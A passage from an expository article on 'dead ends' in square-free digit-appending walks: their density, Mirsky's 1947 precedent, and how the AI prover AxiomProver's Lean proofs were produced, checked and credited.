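All ten digits then fail with probability (1 − ρ)^10, which is about 8.58 × 10^−5. This is the predicted share of dead ends among square-free numbers. Multiplying by ρ gives the predicted density among all positive integers:

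ρ(1 − ρ)^10 ≈ 5.218 × 10^−5, or about one in 19,000.

The model also covers numbers that are not dead ends but lead only to dead ends. Let P_k be the probability that every walk from a given square-free number contains at most k numbers, counting the first. Then P_1 = (1 − ρ)^10. For every walk to contain at most k + 1 numbers, each digit must either fail or lead to a number whose own walks contain at most k. This gives

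P_(k+1) = (1 − ρ + ρP_k)^10.

The probabilities rise from 8.5835 × 10^−5 to a limit of about 8.5950 × 10^−5. They hardly change because a number with several continuations inevitably leads to a dead end only if all of them do. In the model, an infinite walk therefore exists from a given square-free number with probability about 0.99991.

The model for dead ends is much less accurate than Siegel's prediction about regular primes. Siegel's prediction also treats divisibilities as independent random events, but it agrees closely with the data for the first hundred million primes.

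### A dead end with 18 digits

Miller and colleagues found that 231,546,210,170,694,222 is a dead end. The table gives a square that divides each of its continuations.

| Digit appended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2² | 11² | 19² | 7² | 2² | 5² | 3² | 13² | 2² | 17² |

For example, appending 3 gives 49 × 47,254,328,606,264,127.

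Removing digits from the right of this number always leaves a square-free number. So a player who starts from 2 and follows the rules can reach it and get stuck. An infinite walk, if one exists, requires some care in choosing the digits.

The example yields infinitely many other dead ends. The squares in the table are those of the primes from 2 to 19, and their product is 94,083,986,096,100. Adding any multiple of this product to the example gives another number whose ten continuations are divisible by the same squares. About 99% of these numbers are square-free, so they are dead ends. Dead ends therefore have positive density, though this argument alone gives only a tiny lower bound.

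### The density theorem

Chen and colleagues give the exact density in every number base b ≥ 2. In base b, appending the digit d turns N into bN + d, and d runs from 0 to b − 1. The number of dead ends up to X is

c(b)X + O(X/√(log X)),

where the density c(b) is the sum, over all sets S of digits, of

(−1)^|S| × ∏ (1 − ν_p(S)/p²).

Here |S| is the number of digits in S, and the product runs over all primes p. ν_p(S) is the number of remainders n modulo p² for which p² divides either n or bn + d for some digit d in S. Axiom Math asked AxiomProver for the density without giving it this formula.

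The next table compares the densities that Chen and colleagues computed with the random model's prediction, ρ(1 − ρ)^b.

| Base | Density of dead ends | Random model | Model divided by true density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0413 | 0.0935 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.00945 | 0.0366 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 8.16 × 10^−5 | 5.63 × 10^−3 | 69 |
| 7 | 3.08 × 10^−6 | 8.66 × 10^−4 | 281 |
| 10 | 1.317 × 10^−9 | 5.218 × 10^−5 | about 40,000 |

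In base ten, about one number in 760 million is a dead end. The model predicts 52 dead ends among the first million numbers, whereas the true density would give an average of about 0.001. There are so many 18-digit numbers that, at this density, about 1.2 billion of them would be dead ends like the example.

### Why the model fails

The model uses the correct overall share of square-free numbers but does not account for how the other numbers are spaced. Most of those are multiples of 4, 9 or 25, which make up exactly 36% of all integers. Only another 3.2% fail to be square-free because of a larger square. Multiples of a given square are evenly spaced, and the ten continuations of N are consecutive, so they cannot all be multiples of 4, 9 or 25.

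Suppose N is square-free. The three small squares then block the following digits:

- If N is even, 4 blocks 0, 4 and 8. If N is odd, 4 blocks 2 and 6.
- The number 10N + d leaves the same remainder as N + d when divided by 9. Since 9 does not divide N, it blocks exactly one digit from 1 to 8 and never blocks 0 or 9.
- The square 25 blocks 0 if N ends in 0 or 5, and it blocks 5 if N ends in 2 or 7.

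Miller and colleagues had seen these effects in their experiments with actual square-free numbers. The most common digit was 9, which made up 14.6% of the digits appended in the walks. The digits 2 and 6 made up only 5.3% each, because odd square-free numbers are twice as common as even ones.

If a square-free number N is not divisible by 2 or 5, appending 0 gives another square-free number. Neither 4 nor 25 divides 10N, and any other prime square that divided 10N would also divide N. So every dead end is even or a multiple of 5.

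The squares 4, 9 and 25 can block at most five digits. They do so when N ends in 2 and 9 blocks a digit that 4 and 25 miss. In the example, 4 blocks 0, 4 and 8, 25 blocks 5, and 9 blocks 6. This leaves 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9, and each must be blocked by a different prime square, 49 or larger. No such square can divide two of the continuations, because it would also divide their difference, which is at most 9. The example uses the five smallest of these squares, which are 49, 121, 169, 289 and 361.

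A number that is not a multiple of 4, 9 or 25 has only a 5.0% chance of being divisible by a larger square, while in the model every continuation has a 39.2% chance of failing. If the five remaining digits were independent, they would all fail with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The true probability is about 4 in 100 million, because each larger square can rule out at most one of the five digits. For example, 49 accounts for about two of the five percentage points but can rule out only one digit.

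One number N in 36 has remainders modulo 4, 9 and 25 that are as favourable as those in the example. Dividing 4 in 100 million by 36 gives about 1.15 × 10^−9, so numbers of this type make up about 87% of all dead ends. The other dead ends need six or seven large squares.

### Base 2

In base 2 there are only two continuations, 2N and 2N + 1, and one can work out the density by hand.

If N is odd and square-free, so is 2N, and N is not a dead end. If N is even, 2N is a multiple of 4, so appending the digit 0 always fails. An even square-free number is therefore a dead end exactly when 2N + 1 is not square-free. For N = 2, 6, 10 and 14, the values of 2N + 1 are 5, 13, 21 and 29, which are all square-free. The next even square-free number is 22, which is 10110 in binary. Its continuations, 44 = 4 × 11 and 45 = 9 × 5, are both divisible by squares, so 22 is the first dead end.

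The other dead ends up to 100 are 58, 62 and 94. Appending 1 to them gives 117 = 9 × 13, 125 = 5³ and 189 = 27 × 7.

To find the density, start with the even square-free numbers. Square-free numbers leave the remainders 1, 2 and 3 equally often when divided by 4, so a third of them are even. The density of the even ones is 2/π², or about 0.2026. Now subtract those for which 2N + 1 is also square-free. Such an N leaves remainder 2 modulo 4, which accounts for a quarter of all integers. For each odd prime p, p² must divide neither N nor 2N + 1, and this excludes two of the p² possible remainders. The density is therefore

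2/π² − (1/4) × (1 − 2/9)(1 − 2/25)(1 − 2/49)… ≈ 0.2026 − 0.1613 = 0.0413,

in line with the four dead ends up to 100.

The general formula gives the same value as a sum over the four sets of binary digits:

| S | Numbers that must be square-free | Density | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| no digits | N | 0.60793 | + |
| 0 | N and 2N | 0.40528 | − |
| 1 | N and 2N + 1 | 0.48395 | − |
| 0 and 1 | N, 2N and 2N + 1 | 0.32263 | + |

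With these signs the densities add up to 0.04133.

The random model predicts that 15.4% of square-free numbers are dead ends in base 2, but the true share is 6.8%. The digit 0 fails for exactly a third of square-free numbers. The digit 1 also fails for only 20.4% of that third, because 2N + 1 is odd and so cannot be a multiple of 4.

### The proof

For base ten, Chen and colleagues begin by turning the definition of a dead end into a formula. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a prime square divides n. Otherwise it is +1 or −1, depending on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. So μ(n)² is 1 if n is square-free and 0 if it is not, and the product

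μ(N)² × (1 − μ(10N)²) × (1 − μ(10N + 1)²) × … × (1 − μ(10N + 9)²)

is 1 if N is a dead end and 0 otherwise. Adding up this product for all N up to X gives the number of dead ends, D(X).

Multiplying out the ten brackets gives 2^10 = 1,024 terms, one for each set S of digits. The term for S is (−1)^|S| if N is square-free and 10N + d is square-free for every d in S, and 0 otherwise. Let Q_S(X) be the number of N up to X that meet this condition. Then D(X) is the sum of (−1)^|S| Q_S(X) over all 1,024 sets. This step, called inclusion–exclusion, replaces the requirement that some numbers not be square-free with requirements that numbers be square-free, which are easier to work with because they can be imposed one prime at a time.

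If S = {1}, then N and 10N + 1 must both be square-free, so neither can be divisible by 4, 9 or 25, the squares of the three smallest primes. Modulo 4, this rules out only the remainder 0 for N, since 10N + 1 is odd. It rules out 0 and 8 modulo 9, and only 0 modulo 25. That leaves 3, 7 and 24 remainders respectively. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each combination of remainders modulo 4, 9 and 25 corresponds to exactly one remainder modulo 900, so 3 × 7 × 24 = 504 of the 900 remainders are left, or 56%.

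The same method works for all primes up to a cutoff z. The surviving numbers form a pattern that repeats every M numbers, where M is the product of the squares of these primes. The share of numbers that survive is the product of the factors 1 − ν_p(S)/p² for p up to z. The number of survivors up to X is this share times X, with an error of at most M because the last repetition may be incomplete.

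**Large primes.** Some survivors do not belong in Q_S(X), because the square of a prime larger than z divides N or one of the required continuations. For p ≥ 7, each of these at most 11 numbers is divisible by p² for only one remainder of N modulo p², so p removes at most 11(X/p² + 1) values of N. The sum of 1/p² over all primes above z is less than a constant times 1/z. Only primes up to √(10X + 9) have squares small enough to divide any of these numbers, so the +1 terms add at most a constant times √X. In total, large primes remove at most a constant times (X/z + √X) values of N.

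Raising the cutoff z makes X/z smaller but makes M grow very quickly, roughly like e^(2z). Chen and colleagues take z to be about √(log X). When X is 10^100, z is about 15, and the primes up to z are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Then M is 30,030², or about 900 million, which is negligible beside X. The main error is therefore X/z, which gives the X/√(log X) in the theorem.

Replacing the product over primes up to z with the product over all primes changes it by at most a constant times 1/z, which adds an error of the same size. Q_S(X) is therefore X times the product over all primes, plus O(X/√(log X)). Adding the 1,024 results with their signs gives the theorem for base ten.

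The argument for other bases is the same apart from a few small primes. In base ten, 2 and 5 need separate treatment because they divide 10, and 3 because its square can divide two continuations, 10N and 10N + 9. In base b, the exceptions are the primes that divide b and those whose squares are less than b.

The formula's 1,024 terms almost cancel. The term for the empty set is 0.608, but the sum is only about 1.3 billionths, so evaluating it requires knowing each product to well over a dozen decimal places. Chen and colleagues shorten the calculation by observing that, for primes from 7 upward, the factor depends only on how many digits S contains and whether 0 is one of them.

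### Mirsky's theorem of 1947

Miller and Scott Kominers, who had worked on similar walks along the Fibonacci numbers, commented on an earlier version of the paper. After Axiom Math posted the first version, the number theorist Kannan Soundararajan told the authors that Leon Mirsky had proved the result in 1947. Chen and colleagues added a notice saying so beside the Lean files, and the paper's references include Mirsky's article.

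Mirsky's paper, *Note on an asymptotic formula connected with r-free integers*, fills five pages of the *Quarterly Journal of Mathematics*. A number is r-free if no rth power of a prime divides it, so the 2-free numbers are the square-free ones. Mirsky, in *On the Frequency of Pairs of Square-Free Numbers with a Given Difference*, a sequel from 1949, summarizes the theorem. For any distinct integers k₁, …, k_s, the number of n up to x for which n + k₁, …, n + k_s are all r-free is

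Ax + O(x^(2/(r+1)+ε)),

where A is a product over primes and ε is any positive number.

For r = 2, this is almost the count Q_S(X) in the proof above, except that Mirsky's numbers are shifts of n, while a dead end involves N and 10N + d. The theorem as summarized in 1949 therefore does not literally contain the formula for dead ends, but adapting it is routine. For primes from 7 upward, each condition still rules out a single remainder modulo p², and one can count the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 directly. In the sequel, Mirsky notes that the method used there also works for pairs of the form q₁n + k₁ and q₂n + k₂. An elementary inclusion–exclusion step then turns such counts into a density of dead ends.

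Mirsky's error term is also much smaller. For square-free numbers it is about X^(2/3), whereas the 2026 theorem's X/√(log X) is only slightly smaller than X. The difference matters because the density of dead ends is so low. If the hidden constants were 1, the 2026 error term would exceed the main term until X had about 250 quadrillion digits. With an error of X^(2/3), the main term would exceed the error once X had 27 digits. The 2026 method could also have given an error of X/log X, since a cutoff of a quarter of log X still keeps M far below X.

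The sequel slightly improves the error for pairs of square-free numbers with a fixed difference. In the simplest case, where the numbers are consecutive, the density of n for which n and n + 1 are both square-free is the product of 1 − 2/p² over all primes, or about 0.3226. The same number appears in the last row of the base-2 table, where 2N and 2N + 1 are consecutive square-free numbers.

Mirsky was not the first to study such counts. According to the sequel, his 1947 theorem generalizes and sharpens an estimate that S. S. Pillai published in 1936 in a paper on sets of square-free integers. *On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences* (Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Miller and Kominers, calls Mirsky's work "seemingly-forgotten".

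### Can a walk go on for ever?

The density theorem makes an infinite walk more plausible, since dead ends are far rarer than the random model predicted, but it does not prove that one exists. A number that is not a dead end may still lead only to dead ends, and the theorem does not count such numbers. It also describes all integers together, while a player can reach only a small and special selection of them from a given start.

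Miller and colleagues counted the numbers that a player can reach from a one-digit start:

| Digits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable numbers | 6 | 39 | 251 | 1,601 | 10,143 | 64,166 | 405,938 | 2,568,499 |

The last two counts mean that a reachable seven-digit number has 6.33 square-free continuations on average, slightly more than the 6.08 in the random model. Still, only 2.9% of all eight-digit numbers are reachable, compared with 4.5% of seven-digit numbers. Even if almost every integer had a continuation, that alone would not prove that the reachable numbers never run out.

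An infinite walk from a one-digit start exists if and only if there are reachable numbers of every length. If there are, at least one of the six starting digits leads to arbitrarily long numbers, and so does at least one of its continuations. The player can move to such a continuation at every step. The conjecture allows any starting number.

If the player could append any number of digits in one move, the game would be easy to continue, because appending t digits to N can produce any of 10^t consecutive numbers, and for large enough t some of these are square-free. A limit on the number of digits also matters for other sequences. Miller and colleagues proved that no walk along the perfect squares can go on for ever if the player appends one digit at a time. Mosahab and colleagues studied sequences in which a fixed rule produces each term from earlier ones, such as the Fibonacci numbers.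 An infinite walk along the Fibonacci numbers is impossible in any base if the number of digits per move is limited, but it is possible in base ten without a limit.

These proofs depend on the regular growth of the sequences, which gives little information about the prime factors of a number. Chen and colleagues describe the conjecture about square-free walks as open. Mosahab and colleagues mentioned no proof when they reviewed earlier work on digit-appending walks in October 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

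## What the machine did, what Lean checked and what people did

Each of the four results came from an AxiomProver run that started with two or three small text files. One, `.environment`, contained only the Lean version, 4.26.0, and the rest stated the problem in ordinary mathematical language. AxiomProver returned a formal statement, `problem.lean`, and a formal proof, `solution.lean`. The share of the published result that these two files cover varies widely.

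| Result | Files given, besides `.environment` | Files returned | What Lean checked | What rests on written proofs or the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | task.md | problem.lean, solution.lean | The floor-sum identity | Two classical lemmas, the step from the identity to the conjecture, and all the geometry |
| Fel's conjecture | Fel_Conjecture.tex and a one-line task.md | problem.lean, solution.lean | The formula for K_p, for every p | The link between the Hilbert numerator and syzygies |
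| Partial regularity | problem.tex | problem.lean, solution.lean; a separate run produced the files for C = 10 | The bound on the number of exceptional primes | The consequences for class groups, zeta values, cusp forms and K-groups |
| Dead ends | dead-ends.tex and a one-line task.md | problem.lean, with the formula filled in, and solution.lean | The formula for the density in every base | The decimal values |

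### The Chen–Gendron run

AxiomProver received the conjecture with no suggestion of how to prove it, and identified the classical lemmas that turn it into a statement about Jacobi symbols. Lean checked only one step of the resulting proof, the floor-sum identity. Mathlib has the lemmas of Eisenstein and Gauss–Schering for prime k, but the conjecture covers every odd k ≥ 3, so formalizing them would have taken extra work. Axiom Math wanted to test whether the system could discover a proof, not extend a library.

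The formal statement consists of a theorem and the definitions of N_k(n), the number of pairs in the conjecture, and the floor sum F_k(a). The theorem is that if n and n + 1 are both coprime to k, then N_k(n) = F_k(n + 1) − F_k(n). The statement does not involve parity, Jacobi symbols or the number ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋.

The two coprimality hypotheses came from task.md. In the proof, AxiomProver put an underscore in front of their name, which is how Lean users mark a hypothesis that a proof never uses. The theorem that Lean accepted still includes them, but the same argument works without them. The proof of the conjecture needs them only in the part that Lean did not check.

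The Lean proof therefore establishes the conjecture only together with about a page of ordinary mathematics. That page is easy to check by hand, so there is little reason to doubt the result. It is harder to check whether AxiomProver also found the Jacobi-symbol idea, because the Lean files contain only the identity and the evidence is the company's own account. The company also says that nobody gave the system feedback, hints or corrections while it was producing the files.

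### Comparing the statement with the proof

Besides running solution.lean through Lean, someone has to check that its definitions match those in problem.lean, because the file repeats them. If solution.lean defined N_k(n) as F_k(n + 1) − F_k(n), the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept it.

Axiom Math offers a free online tool for this, AXLE (Axiom Lean Engine). Kenny Lau of Axiom Math describes the procedure in an appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026), one of the company's later papers. The reader selects the Lean version, then pastes problem.lean into the `formal_statement` field and solution.lean into the `content` field. If the check succeeds, the solution proves the theorems that problem.lean left open and has not changed any definition. The check succeeded for the Chen–Gendron files.

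AXLE belongs to the company whose work it checks, but a sceptical reader can instead install Lean, run the files and compare the definitions by eye. Neither method includes comparing problem.lean with the conjecture as mathematicians understand it, which only a person can do.

### The Fel run

For Fel's conjecture, Lean checked the whole argument. The file task.md contained one instruction, to state and prove the conjecture in Lean, so AxiomProver had to write the formal statement as well as the proof. Chen and colleagues supplied the conjecture in Fel_Conjecture.tex, along with all the definitions it needs.

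The alternating sums C_r can be defined in more than one way. Commutative algebra defines them from the syzygy degrees, which come from a resolution (the full chain of relations, relations among relations and so on). The formalization instead defines C_r from the coefficients of the Hilbert numerator Q_S. Lean therefore confirmed a formula about a polynomial, a set of gaps and a list of generators. Reading it as a formula about syzygies also requires a standard theorem from the literature, which states that the coefficients of Q_S record the syzygy degrees.

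The choice of definition can also make a problem easier. For instance, defining the polynomials T_n by their generating function A(t) would give a prover the least obvious ingredient of the proof, which it would have to find itself if they were defined by Fel's original alternating sums. The input file therefore matters as much as the output when judging how much a system did on its own.

In its announcement of the proof, Axiom Math called the problem a "stress test" and contrasted research with competitions, where problems are self-contained. The Fel task resembled a competition problem in this respect because people had already gathered the definitions from several papers into one file.

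Lean checked the Lean files, not the article. The two misprints mentioned earlier, a wrong sign in the definition of C_r and a wrong denominator in K₃, remain in a version in which Chen and colleagues thank the journal's referees for helpful corrections. Neither affects the theorem, but the formal proof does not guarantee that a formula copied from the article is correct.

### The partial regularity run

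AxiomProver received only the statement of the theorem and returned about 3,500 lines of Lean. More than 1,000 of them prove the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which the written paper cites without proof. The bound on the number of exceptional primes therefore depends on no outside result, so anyone who accepts Mathlib and the formal statement can accept the theorem.

Axiom Math did not ask the system to prove the theorems of Herbrand and Ribet, Leopoldt's reflection theorem or the main conjecture of Iwasawa theory, and Lean checked none of the corollaries that depend on them. Number theorists have used these results for decades, so the risk of an error is small. But the unchecked corollaries include the congruence for sums of powers, which turned out to hold for every large enough prime, regular or not. A Lean proof of that corollary would probably have exposed the unnecessary hypothesis, as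 one did for the Chen–Gendron identity.

Axiom Math soon found a way to avoid reproving known theorems. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (March 2026) shows that almost no prime is a value of the tau function if the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, is true. For this paper, the company added a file called requirement.md to tell AxiomProver that it could assume the abc conjecture and one published proposition whenever it needed them. Lean then checked that the results follow from those assumptions.

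The same device would have let Lean check the entire Chen–Gendron proof, with the lemmas of Eisenstein and Gauss–Schering as assumptions. But a misstated assumption might be false, and a false assumption would let Lean accept a proof of any statement. Readers therefore have to check the wording of each assumption as carefully as that of the theorem. Assuming published results in Lean proofs has since become common at Axiom Math. Three of the September 2026 results in its list of selected publications come with Lean proofs that assume existing literature.

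### The dead-end run

This was the only one of the four runs that started from a question rather than a statement to prove. The file dead-ends.tex contained the question and a definition of dead ends in every base b, but not the answer. The task was to find a constant c(b) such that the number of dead ends up to X is c(b)X, with an error that becomes negligible compared with X. The other input file, task.md, contained only an instruction to read dead-ends.tex. Chen and colleagues report that AxiomProver found the right formula without further input and wrote it into problem.lean before proving it.

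When the task is to find a number, a person also has to check that the answer is informative, because Lean doesn't test this. For example, a solution could define c(b) as the limiting share of dead ends and prove only that the limit exists. That proof would take work, but it wouldn't show how common dead ends are. The formula here is clearly informative, since it is an explicit sum of products over the primes that a computer can evaluate.

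The formal target was the theorem for all bases, which contains no decimals. The figure of about 1.3 in a billion for base ten comes from a separate calculation that Chen and colleagues describe in an appendix. They report that a shortcut reduces the number of products over primes of at least 7 from 1,024 to 22. Only 10 are needed, because each product depends only on how many nonzero digits are in its set of digits, which can be any number from 0 to 9. The error is harmless, but it is another one in the part of a paper that Lean does not check.

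### What people did

The human work began with choosing the problems. As with Fel's conjecture, Chen and colleagues chose the dead-end problem because they believed it was within reach of the current Mathlib. The Chen–Gendron problem was suitable only because Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron had already reduced the geometry to a count of pairs. Spin parity and the canonical cyclic cover would have been much harder to state in Lean.

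The four problems are an unusual sample of mathematics because all of them have short statements in terms of whole numbers, finite sums, power series or primes. AxiomProver's success on them is weak evidence of how it would have done in February on a problem whose definitions alone take months to formalize.

After the runs, the mathematicians wrote the papers without using AI. A Lean file spells out every rewriting step, every change from one type of number to another and every special case, and it tends to follow whatever route the library makes convenient. To write the partial regularity paper, the mathematicians had to work out the ideas behind the code and then arrange them for a reader. They remark that AxiomProver's proofs do not, at first glance, resemble what they wrote.

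The proofs in the papers, which the earlier sections follow, are therefore partly human reconstructions. They show why the theorems are true, but a reader who wants to see how AxiomProver proved them has to read solution.lean.

The author lists reflect this division of labour. The preprint on Fel's conjecture names 21 people and marks five of them as mathematical contributors, two of whom also count as engineers. The journal version, as Chen and colleagues list it, has only those five as authors and leaves out the other 16, most of whom are engineers.

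People also had to find out what was already known, and for dead ends, nobody at Axiom Math found Mirsky's 1947 article before the preprint went online. Chen and colleagues explain that they relied on the 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues to describe the state of the question accurately, but that paper doesn't cite Mirsky.

### Why Lean could not find Mirsky's theorem

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the axioms. It doesn't check whether someone already published the same conclusion, in 1947 for example, because that doesn't affect any step of the proof.

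A search of formal libraries could catch some repetitions, but only of theorems already written in Lean, and most published mathematics is not there. The search would also have to match results stated in different forms. The title of Mirsky's article mentions neither digits nor walks, so a search for the words in the problem would miss it, although a specialist such as Kannan Soundararajan could see the link.

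The formal proof of the density formula is still valid, although the formula can no longer be called new. Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, so the belief that the partial regularity theorem is new rests on what the mathematicians and the people who commented on their draft knew.

### What outsiders can verify

The input and output files for the four results are public, so anyone can repeat the Lean check. The main practical obstacle is that Lean changes quickly, so a proof written for one version may fail in the next. *Lean 4.26.0 on FreeBSD 15.0-RELEASE*, on the personal website wal.sh, describes the site owner's attempt to rebuild the Chen–Gendron proof. The required version of Lean caused trouble on FreeBSD, a less common operating system, and the owner got around this by using a rented cloud machine. Chen and colleagues have kept the Fel files up to date, and the public package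 now runs on a preliminary release of Lean 4.34.

The files cannot show how a run went, so an outsider cannot confirm that AxiomProver received no hints, or learn how many attempts it needed and how much computing they used. Ken Ono told Axios that in some cases the system had taken roughly 24 hours to go from an open problem to a complete proof, but the article does not identify the cases.

The February papers report four successes and no failures, but they omit the most important number, which is how many other problems Axiom Math tried. Four successes in five attempts would suggest a much more reliable system than four in five hundred.

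### Six conjectures out of ten

A later paper, *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (Chen, Ono and Zhang, 2026), gives a better idea of the success rate, at least for one set of problems. On May 11, 2026, Cristina Ballantine, George Beck, Brooke Feigon and Kathrin Maurischat posted ten conjectures about partitions, which are the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers. Chen, Ono and Zhang gave AxiomProver all ten as separate tasks, and their paper, dated eight days later, reports every outcome.

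For each partition of n, one multiplies together the factors 1 + x^i for its parts i and takes the reciprocal. The conjectures concern the sum of these reciprocals over all partitions of n, or over partitions of a special kind. For n = 2, the partitions are 2 and 1 + 1, and the sum is

1/(1 + x²) + 1/(1 + x)² = (2x² + 2x + 2)/((1 + x²)(1 + x)²).

| Question | Conjectures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
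| Do the numerator and denominator have common factors? | 2, 5, 7 | All proved |
| What are the numerator's values at 1 or −1? | 8, 9, 10 | All proved, number 10 in a corrected form |
| Does the numerator factor? | 1 | Open |
| Do the coefficients rise and fall smoothly? | 3, 4, 6 | 3 and 4 open; 6 false as printed, corrected form open |

AxiomProver found the counterexample to number 6 itself. The conjecture was that the coefficients of certain numerators are log-concave, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours. For n = 4 the coefficients are 4, 10, 18, 18, 20, 18, 18, 10 and 4, and the condition fails because 18 × 18 = 324 is less than 18 × 20 = 360. The mathematicians who posed the conjecture replied that they had meant to exclude n = 4 and n = 5.

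Conjecture 10 also needed a repair. Read literally, the printed formula gives 1/16 for a value that should be 1, so Chen and colleagues had to decide what was intended. Two of the ten conjectures were wrong as printed, which shows why a person needs to read the formal statement even when the source is a careful paper.

AxiomProver's six out of ten can't be read as a general success rate, because all ten problems came from a single paper. Numbers 5 and 7 are also equivalent, so the six proofs settle five separate questions. The conjectures were only days old, so few people can have tried them. But the paper lists the failures, which makes it possible to see where the system did well that May. It solved problems about common factors and exact values, but failed on factorization and the two other questions about the shape of a list of coefficients.

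Chen and colleagues also define their terms more carefully than the February papers do. They use "autonomously" to mean that, once AxiomProver had the input files, nobody intervened in the mathematics of the proof script or repaired it line by line.

### Peer review and outside opinion

In May 2026 Axios reported that, according to Axiom Math, five leading journals had accepted papers with AxiomProver proofs. Axios did not name the journals or the papers. One of the papers is probably the one on Fel's conjecture, which appeared in volume 224 of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*. The partial regularity paper also has a journal version, which Axiom Math's website links to. It is unclear whether a journal has accepted the Chen–Gendron paper. Chen and colleagues have said they will not submit the paper on dead ends, since Mirsky had the result first.

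When a paper comes with a formal proof, referees no longer have to check every step, but they still have to compare the formal statement with the theorem, judge whether the result is new and interesting, and read the exposition. Ono told Axios that, to the company's knowledge, it was the first to publish journal articles explicitly paired with formal proofs of this kind. Journals had published formal proofs before, including one in 2017 of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, but people had written those.

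Few mathematicians outside the company have publicly assessed the results. The most detailed comments come from the Lean forum discussion, where Adam Topaz found the Chen–Gendron file elementary and Timothy Chow cautioned against judging a problem's difficulty before many people have tried it. In their survey of Vandiver's conjecture, Guo and Tao accept the partial regularity theorem and credit it to the February paper.

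Other AI results in mathematics followed the February papers in 2026. In May, about a week before the Axios article, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Axiom Math reports that in October AxiomProver sharpened a recent theorem about the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The company also lists a December paper on the extended Riemann hypothesis for a large family of number fields.
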